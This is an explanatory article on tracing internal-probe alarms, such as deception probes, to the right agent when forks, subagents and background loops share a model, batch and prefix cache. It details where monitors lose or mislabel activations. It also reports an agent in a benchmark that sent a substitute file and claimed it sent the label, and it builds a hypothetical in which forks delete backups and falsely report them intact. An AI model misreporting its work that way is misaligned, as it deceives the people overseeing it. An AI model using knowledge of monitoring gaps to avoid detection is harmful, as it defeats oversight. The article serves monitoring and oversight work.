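# Attributing internal monitoring signals in systems that run many AI agents

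## What is being attributed, and to whom

In the monitoring of AI agents, attribution means tracing a warning signal to the agent it concerns. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, together with software that runs commands, opens files and sends messages for it. People who oversee agents use two kinds of signal. Behavioural signals are the commands an agent issues and the reports it writes. Internal signals are derived from the numbers the model computes while it reads and writes. Little attribution is needed when one user talks to one model. But many products now start several agents for a single task, and these agents often share a model, processors and even stored intermediate results. An alarm can then be lost, counted twice or assigned to the wrong agent.

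### Tokens, activations and probes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how the model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small neural network works on the current token alone. Both steps add their results to the vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. An activation is a vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. Most probes take their input from the residual stream.

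A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and returns a score. To make one, researchers collect examples with known labels, say honest and deceptive answers, record the model's activations on them, and fit a weight vector w and a constant b. For a new activation x the simplest probe computes

score = σ(w · x + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the monitoring software records a flag. For a whole prompt the software also has to combine the scores of many tokens into one, for example by taking their average or their maximum.

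Probes need little extra computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best ones did about as well as Gemini models prompted to detect them, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google drew on the findings when it put such probes into Gemini. A probe can also trigger an intervention before the model writes any harmful text. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a library for running probes on live traffic and reports a test with a toxicity probe on GPT-2, a small model. The probe scored a friendly remark about a recipe at 0.025 and an insult at 0.991, and in the second case the library cut the reply off after one token.

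A probe's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Deception probes have reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 in some tests and 0.374 in another. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing.) *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) offers a reason for such reversals. If researchers fit a probe only on cases where the model should answer truthfully, the true answer and the answer the task calls for are the same in every example. The probe may have learned to track either one, and they differ when the task calls for a lie. A flag on its own therefore shows that a score crossed a threshold, but does not establish that deception occurred.

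For every token, each attention layer computes a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which holds the content. The server keeps these keys and values in the KV cache. When the model processes a later token, each attention layer finds the keys relevant to that token and draws on the corresponding values. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 separate links through the cache from the first 100 tokens to the prediction made at the 101st.

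A request is one call to the server that runs the model, and includes the prompt and the tokens generated from it. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the model remembers nothing between requests, so the software sends the whole conversation again each time. Prefix caching reduces the repeated computation. If a new request begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one, the server reuses the stored keys and values for those tokens and computes only what follows. If one token changes, the server has to recompute everything after it.

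### Agents, subagents and forks

The harness is the software around the model. It builds the prompts, executes the tool calls and can start other agents. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a test of "an agent" as a test of the harness and model working together. This matters for attribution because some of what an agent does comes from the harness rather than the model.

An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context, the text it is currently working from. The word "copy" is loose, because many instances can use the same weights, the numbers fixed by training, on the same machine. An overseer can't tell instances apart by their hardware. Beckmann and Butlin point out that one GPU can process many conversations in parallel, while successive steps of one conversation can run in different data centres. They distinguish the physical instance, a piece of hardware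 running the model, from the virtual instance, the model as it takes part in a single conversation. An overseer usually wants to find the virtual instance.

A subagent is an instance that another agent starts to do part of its task. According to Anthropic, an ordinary subagent in Claude Code begins with a fresh context and a short description of its job, and returns only a summary. A fork is a subagent that begins with a full copy of its parent's conversation. Because the copy is exact, the fork's first request can use the parent's cache.

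The harness also starts some instances that no agent asked for, called background loops, typically to tidy up or take notes. A blogger's walkthrough of Claude Code's source, *读 Claude Code 源码* (2026), quotes a comment describing one, a forked subagent that periodically extracts key information from the current conversation and keeps a file of notes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a broader version called dreaming, a scheduled process that looks for patterns in past sessions and edits the memory that later agents will read.

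### The running example: P, F1, F2 and M

Suppose an engineer has been working with an agent, P, for most of a day, and their conversation has reached 96,000 tokens. P starts two forks, F1 and F2. Each inherits the 96,000 tokens and gets its own 400 tokens of instructions. Meanwhile, the harness starts a background loop, M, which reviews the same conversation and updates a memory file. All four instances use the same weights. A deception probe monitoring the server fires once.

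F1 and F2 now each have a prompt of 96,400 tokens, 99.6% of which is identical to P's conversation. An overseer who compares what the forks have read will find almost no difference, although one may have instructions to write a status report and the other to delete files.

"The model did it" is true of this flag, and might satisfy a developer deciding whether to retrain the model. But it is nearly useless to the engineer's company, which has four processes running and has to decide which of them to stop. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) open *How to Count AIs* with a similar case. A home assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection, and months later the FBI calls because the household's network has been using a defence contractor's network. They ask whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen. For their purposes, the answer depends on goals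 as well as on memory and tasks. An overseer who wants to know which process to stop has an easier problem and can count instances, provided the records distinguish them.

### The chain of identities

To get from the flag to somebody who can act on it, an overseer has to establish five identities in turn.

| Identity | What it picks out | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor row | The numbers for one token in one processing step | Row 212 of a step that mixes tokens from several customers |
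| Request | One call to the server | The third call made for F1 |
| Instance | One running copy with its own context | F1 |
| Run | All the work on one task, by every instance that takes part | The job on which P, F1, F2 and M are at work |
| Principal | The person or organisation for whom the run takes place | The engineer's company |

A tensor is a block of numbers, here with one row per token. The chain starts with a row because that is what a probe reads. Khatri explains that a busy server stacks tokens from many requests into one tensor, and that the arrangement changes at every step. The overseer traces the row to a request, the request to an instance, which may have made hundreds of requests, and the instance to a run. The link from instance to run is less clear-cut than in the table, because a loop like Anthropic's dreaming reads the sessions of many agents and need not belong to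 any one run. The final step links the AI's action to a human principal. Arbel and colleagues call this link thin identity and compare it to the rules that require banks to know their customers.

Each match depends on the one before. If the software assigns the row to the wrong request, the overseer will confidently identify the wrong company, even if the records further up are flawless. Small error rates also add up. If four matches are each correct 99% of the time, independently, about 4% of flags are misattributed.

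Forks complicate attribution further because F1 inherits much of its context from P. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) suggests that when an instance is created by forking another or merging two, its identifier should include information about its ancestors. If P had picked up a malicious instruction at token 40,000, F1 and F2 would both have inherited it, and an identifier that said only "F1" would hide the common origin. The paper also raises the possibility, without giving measurements, that two instances on one GPU might disturb each other's computations through implementation errors or shortcuts in the arithmetic.

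### Three questions that one flag can raise

A complete chain of identities tells the overseer where the computation took place. That is often taken to settle the matter, and it shouldn't be, because a flag can raise three separate questions:

- Which computation produced the signal?
- Whose text is the signal about?
- Which agent caused the harm?

The first two can differ because a model computes activations for everything it reads as well as for what it writes. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows this incidentally. Nine models carried out everyday tasks in simulated applications such as email and shopping, and an automated judge compared each agent's report with the record of what it had observed and done. The researchers then replayed transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and fitted probes to that model's activations. On transcripts written by Gemini,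 the probe for outright false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979, so the activations of a model reading a text can carry a signal about the model that wrote it. The test had only 37 deceptive transcripts. The probes were also trained on replays, so it remains open how often a probe trained on a model's own writing would fire on text written by another.

Attributing harm requires yet another kind of evidence. One agent in the same benchmark had to forward a return label but could not open the attachment. It wrote a text file with the original filename, sent that instead, and reported that it had sent the printable label. Only the record of its tool calls shows the substitution.

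Suppose F2 is told to free some disk space and deletes the company's backups. F1, told to write a status report, finds the backup folder gone but writes that the backups are intact. The report returns to P's conversation, where M reads it while taking notes, and the probe fires on M's activations at the word "intact". M's computation produced the signal, F1 wrote the text, and F2 deleted the backups. P did none of these things, though it may have phrased F2's instructions carelessly. Whether that makes P the agent at fault is a question for a later step. There may not be a single agent at fault. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agent systems break down, observes that failures of planning and coordination often cannot be attributed to one faulty agent.

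### What a wrong answer costs

If an overseer traces the flag in this example to M and stops there, they shut down the note-taker, while F1 goes on writing false reports and F2 goes on deleting files. The engineer now has reason to think the problem is over, which is arguably worse than having had no alarm. Arbel and colleagues make a corresponding point about law, that penalizing the wrong AI does nothing to deter the one that misbehaved.

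False alarms also become more misleading. Suppose the engineer pasted a page of a spy novel into the conversation early on, and one line pushes the probe over its threshold. If the server computes that line separately for P, F1, F2 and M, the probe fires four times, and the overseer sees what look like four independent warnings about four agents, though all four come from the same mistake about one line.

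Such mistakes will not be rare if operators want probes that catch a large share of deception. When Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of honest turns raised an alarm, their probe for false claims caught 18.9% of deceptive transcripts. It caught 56.8% at a 2% false-alarm rate and all of them at 5%. The agents in the benchmark took 16 turns on average. If errors on different turns were independent, a 5% rate per turn would mean that 56% of honest 16-turn transcripts raise at least one false alarm, even without any forks.

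## Matching activations to requests in a batched inference server

A tensor row doesn't identify the conversation it came from. Monitoring software has to work that out at every step from records of what the server was processing, because a conversation's row can change between steps.

### Why the rows move

A server handles a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the prompt, usually many tokens at a time, and produces the first output token. During decode, it adds one token per step and processes only the newest one. Decoding a single request wastes most of a GPU's computing capacity, since the GPU must load all the model's weights to compute one token. Servers therefore process many requests together in a batch. With continuous batching, requests can join and leave between steps, so no request has to wait for a whole batch to finish.

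Gordic's *Inside vLLM* explains how vLLM, a popular open-source inference engine, batches requests. At each step, vLLM joins the tokens of all the scheduled requests end to end into one "super sequence". Each layer then processes a single tensor of shape [T, d], with one row of d numbers for each of the T tokens. Position numbers and masks ensure that a token attends only to tokens from its own request, even when neighboring rows belong to different customers.

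According to *CoRun* (2026), a paper on making inference reproducible, the number of requests in a batch, the number of tokens and the slot each token occupies can all change from one step to the next. This happens partly because requests finish and new ones take their slots. The server may also split a long prompt into chunks and process them over several steps, a technique called chunked prefill.

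A monitor also can't rely on a request keeping a fixed slot in the batch. vLLM's *Model Runner V2 Design Document* describes a newer core for the engine that gives each request a permanent row in a table of request states. But at each step the engine gathers its inputs from that table in an order that usually depends on the attention code, so the permanent row is not the row a probe reads. The engine also prepares the next step while the GPU is executing the current one, so a monitor that looks up the layout at the wrong moment can attach the next step's labels to the current step's activations.

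### From a row to a token

Undercurrent, Khatri's probe library, rebuilds the map at every step. It works through hooks, which are functions that run whenever a chosen layer finishes. The first hook to fire in a step reads the list of requests in row order, and later hooks in that step reuse the result. For each request r the library needs three numbers:

- n[r], how many of its tokens are in this step
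- c[r], how many of its tokens the server has already processed
- L[r], the length of its prompt

It then runs this procedure, here in slightly simplified notation:

```
offset = 0
for each request r, in row order:
    if r is not registered: stop with an error
    for i = 0 to n[r] - 1:
        pos = c[r] + i
        generated = (pos >= L[r])
        emit (row = offset + i, r, pos, generated, pos - L[r])
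        if generated: G[r] = G[r] + 1
    offset = offset + n[r]
```

The offset is the row at which the current request begins, so it starts at zero. If the library has no record of a request, it raises an error, because a guess would silently shift the labels. The inner loop goes through the request's tokens. A token's position in its conversation is the number of tokens already processed plus its place in this step. If that position is past the end of the prompt, the model generated the token; otherwise, the model is reading it from the prompt. The library then emits the label for the row. The last item in the label is the token's position relative to the end of the prompt, with −1 for the final prompt token and 0 for the first generated one. G[r] is the running count of generated tokens. Finally, the offset increases by n[r], to the row where the next request begins.

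In the running example, shortly after the forks have started, P has kept working and is decoding at position 96,200. F1 is prefilling its 400 tokens of instructions, and M is writing its notes. Suppose P's current prompt was 96,150 tokens long and M's was 96,300.

| Request | c | n | L | Rows | Positions | Kind of token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 96,200 | 1 | 96,150 | 0 | 96,200 | Generated |
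| F1 | 96,000 | 400 | 96,400 | 1 to 400 | 96,000 to 96,399 | Prompt |
| M | 96,312 | 1 | 96,300 | 401 | 96,312 | Generated |

F1 starts at position 96,000 because the server reuses P's cached keys and values for all earlier tokens, which therefore have no rows. A flag on row 212 belongs to F1. F1's rows begin at offset 1, so i is 211 and the flagged token is at position 96,211, in the middle of F1's instructions.

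In the next step, F1 has finished its prefill and the tensor has only three rows. P is still row 0, F1 is row 1 with its first generated token, and M has moved from row 401 to row 2. A monitor that kept the old map would assign row 2 to F1's token at position 96,001. If the probe fired there, the log would attribute M's generated text to F1 and label it as input. The old map would still match row 1 to F1, but only by chance and with the wrong position.

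This mistake is easy to catch because the old map has 402 rows and the new tensor has three. An outdated map is more dangerous during steady decoding. If P finishes and another customer's request takes over row 0, the tensor still has three rows, so counting them won't reveal the error. Row counts are also unreliable because some rows may not belong to any request. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) explains that many servers record the GPU's operations in advance for a fixed set of batch sizes and pad smaller batches to fit.

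### Other ways to keep the labels attached

vLLM-Lens, an open-source plug-in for vLLM, gets the same match from two lists that the engine already keeps. One, query_start_loc, holds the row boundaries between requests, and the other, req_ids, holds their names in order. In the worked step they are

query_start_loc = [0, 1, 401, 402] and req_ids = [P, F1, M].

Rows query_start_loc[i] through query_start_loc[i+1] - 1 belong to request number i. F1 is request number 1 and has rows 1 to 400. In the next step the boundaries become [0, 1, 2, 3]. The boundaries are the successive values of the offset in Undercurrent's procedure, so the two tools will assign each row to the same request as long as both read the current step.

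vLLM-Lens cuts out each request's slice, moves it to ordinary memory and returns it when generation ends. It also trims the end of the slice, because the scheduler often runs a few tokens past the point where the reply stops. The boundaries alone do not separate what F1 wrote from what it read. For that an overseer also needs the prompt length, which Undercurrent builds into every label.

Both tools use Python hooks, which conflict with CUDA graphs, one of the main ways of making servers fast. A CUDA graph records a sequence of GPU operations, which the server replays without going back to Python for each one. Replay skips the hooks, so Undercurrent has to run vLLM in its slower eager mode. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, tested vLLM Hook, an IBM plug-in whose hooks prevented replay and made generation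 wait for each copy. Even at one request per second, the first token took 152 to 252 milliseconds to arrive, against 12 to 34 without the plug-in. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, describe IBM's rebuilt version, which captures activations inside the graph and adds only a small decoding overhead.

When activations are captured inside a graph, no Python code is there to label them, so the labels have to be supplied separately. DMI, a capture library built by Yu and colleagues, matches labels to activations by order. Before each step, the server already knows which requests and tokens it will process, so DMI queues their labels in the order in which the capture points will fire. The GPU copies the unlabelled activations into a buffer, and a separate thread pairs the oldest activation with the oldest label. This is fast because the GPU never waits for a label, but the match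 depends entirely on the buffer and the queue staying aligned. If one entry went missing, every later activation would get its neighbour's label.

OrigaMI, the system Blum and colleagues built, uses a table of bits at a fixed place in GPU memory, with one bit for each request-probe pair. The server refills the table at every step, and each probe looks up which rows it should act on. OrigaMI can't yet apply different probes to requests that share a cached prefix. This matters for forks, because an operator couldn't put an extra probe on F1 while leaving P alone.

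### The right request with the wrong reading

Even when the map from activations to requests is correct, a probe's score means very little if the hook captures the wrong tensor. In vLLM's version of Llama, a layer leaves its last addition to the residual stream for the next layer to perform, because combining it with another operation saves time. The layer therefore returns two tensors, the output of its small neural network (the MLP) and the sum so far. A simple hook takes only the first, so the probe receives the MLP's contribution instead of the whole stream.

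Undercurrent adds the two tensors and stores the sum separately, because vLLM later overwrites both. It raises an error if a layer returns anything unrecognised. To check that Undercurrent reads the right activations, Khatri loaded a tiny Llama and a tiny GPT-2, both with random weights, into vLLM and into Hugging Face Transformers, a standard library that runs models more simply. The test required the two libraries' activations for the same prompt to agree at the first and last layers, token by token, to within one part in a thousand. Reading the MLP output by mistake would produce an error about as large as the activations themselves, which this test would catch. Undercurrent passed on an NVIDIA L4 GPU.

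That is good evidence that the library reads the right tensor, but the evidence on row matching is more limited. Khatri tested the mapping procedure on hand-built layouts, including chunked prompts, reused slots and requests that skip a step. The GPU test had only one other request in progress, while a busy server may have hundreds.

Capturing activations can also change the model's outputs. Yu and colleagues compared Qwen3-0.6B's outputs with and without DMI's capture points, and most placements left them bit-for-bit identical. Capturing the attention queries and keys at the usual 16-bit precision changed the outputs slightly, because it stopped the compiler from merging some operations.

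Some probes carry information from token to token, such as a running average of scores. If all copies of a probe store that average in a shared variable, F1's high scores will raise M's average, and the probe may wrongly flag M even though every row went to the right request. Undercurrent creates a new probe for each request and does not load probe classes that declare a shared list or dictionary.

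Large models bring a different risk, duplicate records, because they run on several GPUs. One common arrangement, tensor parallelism, splits each layer's weights across the GPUs, which then combine their partial results so that each holds the same residual stream. A monitor that captured the stream on all four GPUs of a server would record four flags for one token. vLLM-Lens captures it on only one GPU. Undercurrent refuses to run with several workers unless the operator overrides the check. It then merges the results and removes duplicates, but Khatri has validated it only with one worker. DMI runs separately on each GPU and tags every record with that GPU's place in the arrangement, so whoever analyses the records has to join them by request and token to avoid overcounting.

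Finally, some flags report a problem with a probe rather than an agent's behavior. An operator can make Undercurrent pause generation until a probe returns a verdict, with a time limit. If the limit passes, the library substitutes a preset verdict, either to continue or to abort, so an aborted request may mean only that the probe was slow. By default, after five timeouts or errors in a row, counted across all requests, the library removes the time limit for that probe and sends a flag to the log. An overseer who mistakes this flag for a detection will look for a responsible agent when there is none. On vLLM, a slow probe on F1 also stalls every other request in the batch.

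Even after a correct abort, F1 would produce at least one more token, and perhaps a few under heavy load, because vLLM schedules a whole step before it checks for aborted requests.

### When the monitor can't keep up

Activations take up a lot of space. In *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, Schmitt-Ulms calculates that four layers of an 8,000-token sequence take 268 megabytes on Qwen3-8B. At that rate, P's 96,000 tokens would need about 3.1 gigabytes. If probes or data links fall behind, the monitor has to slow the server or lose data.

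Khatri tested this choice with a deliberately slow probe on GPT-2, running on a laptop CPU. The probe waited 100 milliseconds on each activation, about twice as long as the model took per token, and its queue held four activations. Each run generated 1,008 activations for the probe.

| When the queue is full | Processed | Dropped | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the oldest | 479 | 529 | 20.6 |
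| Drop the newest | 503 | 505 | 19.7 |
| Block generation | 1,008 | 0 | 9.9 |
| (No probe) | – | – | 21.3 |

Dropping activations kept the model near full speed, but the probe missed about half the tokens. A lie that raises the score on a single token would have roughly an even chance of being missed. Blocking lost no activations but cut the speed by 53%. By default, Undercurrent drops the oldest activations and counts the losses for each request. Those counts need to be reported with the verdict, because "no flag in 1,008 tokens" is a much stronger claim about F1 than "no flag in the 479 tokens that the probe saw".

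By default, DMI stalls the server to keep all the data. It can instead stop observing some requests entirely. In a prefill test with far more data than the link between GPU and CPU could carry, this reduced the slowdown from 692% to 56%.

An operator who runs agents should check which requests DMI drops. One built-in rule drops the newest requests because older ones are expected to finish sooner. When P forks, the newest requests are those of F1 and F2, so this rule could hide a burst of forks just as it starts. Another rule keeps requests whose prompts begin with a chosen text, but it can't separate F1 from P because their prompts begin with the same 96,000 tokens. The operator would have to select by request ID instead, which DMI also allows.

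### Coverage and cost

vLLM now has an extraction feature of its own, which stores activations alongside the KV cache and saves one file per request. The file's name is the request ID, and it contains the token IDs next to the activations, so the monitor needs no row map. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* documentation does warn against letting untrusted users choose their own file paths, because they could write anywhere on the server. That would include another request's file. The option is off by default.

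The table compares this feature with the other three tools. The tests used different hardware and captured different amounts of data, so only the two rows for the A100 test are directly comparable.

| Tool | Captures | Tokens | Test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undercurrent | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs, final normalisation | Prompt and generated | GPT-2, laptop CPU, without vLLM | Within 7% of the baseline speed, close to the noise |
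| vLLM-Lens | Residual stream | Prompt and generated | OPT-30B, one GPU, one layer | About 20% slower than plain vLLM |
| vLLM's own extraction | Hidden states at chosen layers | Prompt; generated as an option | Qwen3-4B, one A100, prefill only | 20% to 42% lower throughput |
| DMI | Residual stream, queries, keys, values, MLP tensors, logits and others | Prompt and generated | Qwen3-4B, one A100, prefill only | 2% to 14% lower throughput |
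| DMI | Hidden states and logits, or a wider custom set | Prompt and generated | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, one H100, without vLLM | 0.4% to 6.8% |

Undercurrent's overhead figure was measured on a laptop, so it is a weak guide to a real server, and Khatri makes no claim about GPUs. Eight small neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of a step. In Yu and colleagues' tests, vLLM took about 7 milliseconds per token to run Llama-3.1-8B. If the probes took as long there as on the laptop, they would add about 18%, not counting the time to copy activations off the GPU.

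The A100 comparison comes from DMI's own developers, in ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*. The gap grew with load. With one request at a time, the overhead was 14.0% for DMI and 20.4% for vLLM's feature. With 32, it was 2.7% for DMI and 41.7% for vLLM's feature, although DMI was capturing about 13 times as much data. Neither run included the overhead of saving to disk. Yu and colleagues reported an average overhead of about 6% for DMI on live traffic with vLLM. OrigaMI may have even lower overhead for simple probes. Blum and colleagues measured an average loss of 1.84% across nine applications and four models on A100s, and a probe that read a single layer had one of the smallest losses.

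For very large models, vLLM-Lens has the strongest record. Its developers ran three lie-detection probes over 371 samples on the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5 in under four and a half minutes on a cluster of H100s. vLLM's own feature works across several GPUs in one machine, but the operator must turn off chunked prefill, which is awkward for agents with long histories. If P's cache entry had expired, the server would have to process all 96,000 tokens in one step while other requests waited.

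Accounts of vLLM's feature differ on which tokens it saves because the feature has changed. When Schmitt-Ulms introduced it, it saved only prompt tokens, which ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* lists as a limitation. The current documentation describes a setting that also saves generated tokens, but it is off by default. An operator who leaves it off will collect nothing while F1 writes that the backups are intact. That statement first reaches the monitor when F1's report becomes part of P's next prompt, and the file that contains it carries the ID of P's request.

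## Shared prefixes and the activations a monitor never sees

F1's 96,400-token prompt took up only 400 rows of the tensor, because the server reused P's keys and values for the rest. Attention uses only the keys and values of past tokens, so the server doesn't recompute their hidden states, which are the residual-stream vectors that most probes read. F1's probe therefore reads 0.4% of F1's prompt.

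This loss caused problems in vLLM-Omni, an extension of vLLM for models that handle speech and images in several stages, because later stages needed the missing vectors. vLLM's *Enable Prefix Caching with Hidden-State I/O* (2026) gives an example with two short text prompts, in which the second prompt returned 25 rows of hidden states with prefix caching on and 57 with it off.

A monitor can't reconstruct the missing activations from the cache either. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer computes a token's key and value from a vector of 4,096 numbers, but the key and value together contain only 2,048, so many different vectors would produce the same cache entry.

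### How much agents read from the cache

Coding agents get nearly all their input from the cache. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs of 357,161 model calls by 43 developers using Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The providers served 95.7% of the 54.9 billion input tokens from cache, and the median call had about 119,000 cached tokens and 875 uncached ones. The sessions were the research team's own, so other workplaces may differ. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 99.3% of input tokens came from cache for Claude Code at one company, and 86.4% for a GLM model on the company's own vLLM server.

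The 95.7% figure counts a token again every time a later call re-sends it, so the share of text that escapes monitoring can be lower. If a probe was running when P first read a file, it scored the file then. The gap matters if the operator switched the probe on later or attached a new one only to F1, or if the old score is stored under a request ID that nobody connects with F1.

Cache entries also expire, which causes the opposite problem of repeated flags. *TokTier* (2026) calculates from the same logs that the cached share of a call averaged 0.96 after a pause of under a minute, but 0.17 after a pause of over an hour. If the engineer takes a long lunch, P's next call will probably recompute most or all of the conversation. The line from the spy novel will then set off the probe again, under a new request ID.

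Some servers also process an agent's output twice. Zhu and colleagues infer from the token counts that the servers for Claude models and GPT-5.5 mostly do this, while those for GPT-5.4 mostly keep the cache entries from the first pass. When F1 writes that the backups are intact, a probe could fire as F1 generates the sentence and again when the server processes it in the prompt for F1's next call. Across the whole trace, the servers computed 5.3 prompt tokens for every token of new text from a user or tool. A monitor that counts flags without checking whether the text was processed before will overcount.

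### Why the forks inherit the same activations

Recomputing the prefix separately for F1 and F2 would produce no new evidence about either of them. Let x[t] be the token at position t and h[l, t] its activation after layer l. Then

h[0, t] = embedding of x[t]

h[l, t] = f_l(h[l−1, 1], …, h[l−1, t])

The function f_l stands for everything that layer l does. It takes no input from positions after t, because the model uses causal attention, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. P, F1 and F2 have the same first 96,000 tokens, so their activations there agree at layer 0. If the activations agree at one layer, they agree at the next, and so on to the top. F2's instructions to delete files come later and can't change any of them. Kong, Lin and Cao (2026), in *SARP*, state the same property for keys and values, on the condition that the requests use the same model and configuration.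 (A cache that returns entries from the wrong configuration is a separate failure.)

In practice the match isn't perfect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that turning on prefix caching changed the generated text for 30% to 52% of prompts across three model families, although vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* says it "won't change model outputs". A likely reason is rounding. The GPU may add the same numbers in a different order when it processes a different number of tokens at once, which changes the sums slightly. If two next tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then diverge. The percentages are therefore little guide to how far a probe's score would move. A score near the threshold could still cross it on recomputation, which is a good reason to save the score as well as the flag.

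F1's 400 new tokens attend to the prefix, so the prefix does influence the rows that F1's probe reads. A probe on those rows may still miss what the prefix contained. *Speculative Probing* (2026) notes that the last token's hidden state carries rich information about the input, but it also shows cases where a probe on that state alone is not enough.

### Who should get an inherited flag

If P read a malicious instruction at token 40,000, a flag at that token records one event that F1, F2 and M all inherited. An operator could assign the flag to the first writer, the request that put that text into the cache. They could copy it to every reader, meaning every instance with the text in its context. Or they could attach it to the shared segment of text and link that segment to its readers.

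| Policy | False alarm on the spy novel | Malicious instruction at token 40,000 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First writer | One alarm, on P | Alarm on P only | The owner depends on cache timing |
| Every reader | Four alarms | Alarms on all four instances | The count grows with every fork |
| Shared segment with links | One alarm, linked to four instances | One alarm and a list of four instances to check | Somebody has to maintain the links |

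Assigning flags to the first writer takes no extra work, because the row map already does it. But if P's cache entries expire and F1 makes the next call, F1 recomputes the prefix and becomes the owner of a flag on text that P read hours earlier. Shared system prompts make the assignment even more arbitrary, since the flag goes to whichever session called first. An overseer who stops only the owner also leaves the other instances running with the malicious instruction in their contexts.

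Copying the flag to every reader is safer for containment, but if P had started fifty forks, the spy novel would produce 52 alarms, counting P and M.

Linking the flag to a shared segment avoids both problems, and I think most operators should prefer it.

The caches already contain much of what this policy needs. As Anwar and Keshvadi (2026), in *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture*, explain, vLLM divides a prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and reuses only whole blocks, while SGLang, another open-source engine, can reuse a prefix of any length. vLLM identifies each block by a chained hash:

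ID[i] = hash(ID[i−1], tokens in block i)

Each block's ID therefore depends on everything up to the end of that block. Token 40,000 is in block 2,500, counting from zero, and that block has the same ID for P, F1, F2 and M. An auditor who has the prompts' token IDs can recompute the chain and find every reader, even after the server has dropped the cache entries.

Live links are harder to get. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management, describes reference counts that stop a server from deleting a block still in use, but these counts only show how many users a block has, not which ones. SGLang's *Session-Aware Radix Cache* comes closer by registering cached segments to the sessions that use them. It does this to decide what to evict, so an operator would have to copy the links into a permanent log.

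The log also has to follow an agent when its cache moves. In one option NVIDIA describes for its Dynamo serving framework, a subagent's first turn uses the lead agent's cached prefix from a shared tree. Later turns skip the tree and restore the subagent's keys and values from a separate slot. A monitor that looked only at the tree would lose track of the subagent after its first turn.

Hash links break when a harness replaces a long conversation with a summary, which happened at least once in 9.7% of the sessions Zhu and colleagues studied. If the summary repeats the malicious instruction, it does so in new tokens, whose block IDs don't match the flagged one.

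### When missing rows corrupt the labels

Code that doesn't account for the cache can assign activations to the wrong request. In *Hidden states is not correctly acquired for batched processing*, fuvty reported a case in SGLang where four prompts returned one, three, zero and zero rows of hidden states instead of one each.

Dutch-voyage (2025), in *fix wrong indexing for hidden states when prefix-cache take effect*, traced the error to the code that divides the tensor among requests. The code moved forward by each request's full prompt length, although the tensor contained only the uncached rows. If F1 and F2 prefilled together, the tensor would have 800 rows. The code would try to take 96,400 rows for F1, so F1 would get all 800 and F2 would get none. A flag on F2's instructions to delete files would then be attributed to F1.

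The proposed fix moves forward by the number of newly computed tokens, here 400. A commenter who tried it with repeated prompts still got only one row per prompt. The fix divides the rows correctly but can't supply rows that the server never computed.

Missing values can also look like real ones. *Fix prompt_logprobs non-determinism with prefix caching* (factnn, 2026) describes such a bug in vLLM's log-probabilities, which measure the probability the model assigned to each prompt token. The code reserved memory without clearing it, and after a cache hit nothing overwrote the cached positions, so the results changed with the order of requests. A monitor should therefore mark cached tokens as unread. If it gave them a score of zero instead, it would count 96,000 unread tokens as honest.

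### Recomputing or storing the activations

The simplest remedy is to compute the prefix again. According to a vLLM guide hosted by Mintlify, setting `skip_reading_prefix_cache` makes a request ignore existing cache entries while still writing its own. Doing this routinely is expensive. At the Claude Opus list prices Zhu and colleagues used, 96,000 tokens cost 48 cents fresh and about 5 cents from cache. Over a hundred calls, that is $48 compared with $4.80, while the average session in their trace cost $9.70 in total. Recomputation makes more sense for investigating a particular suspicion, provided the operator has kept the exact tokens and the same model.

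A server can instead store hidden states next to the KV cache. For four layers of P's conversation, this takes the 3.1 GB mentioned earlier (96,000 tokens × 4 layers × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes).

LMCache's *Hidden states* documents HiddenStateStore, a store of this kind in a caching library for inference servers. It is designed for multi-stage models, but a monitor could use it too. It saves hidden states in chunks under the same keys as the KV cache, in a separate pool of ordinary memory. The example configuration gives the pool 4 GiB, enough for one conversation of P's length at 16-bit precision but not two. The store returns vectors at 32-bit precision, so P's would take up 6.3 GB when retrieved.

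The store's eviction rules suit a pipeline better than an audit. If the server has evicted a chunk's keys and values, the store drops the matching hidden states at the next retrieval. But a full pool can also lose hidden states while their keys and values remain in use. Retrieval also stops at the first gap. P's conversation fills 375 chunks of 256 tokens. If the hidden states of the 100th chunk are gone, the monitor gets only the first 25,344 tokens, even if the 275 later chunks are intact. F1 would still attend to the malicious instruction at token 40,000, but its monitor would have no activations for that token.

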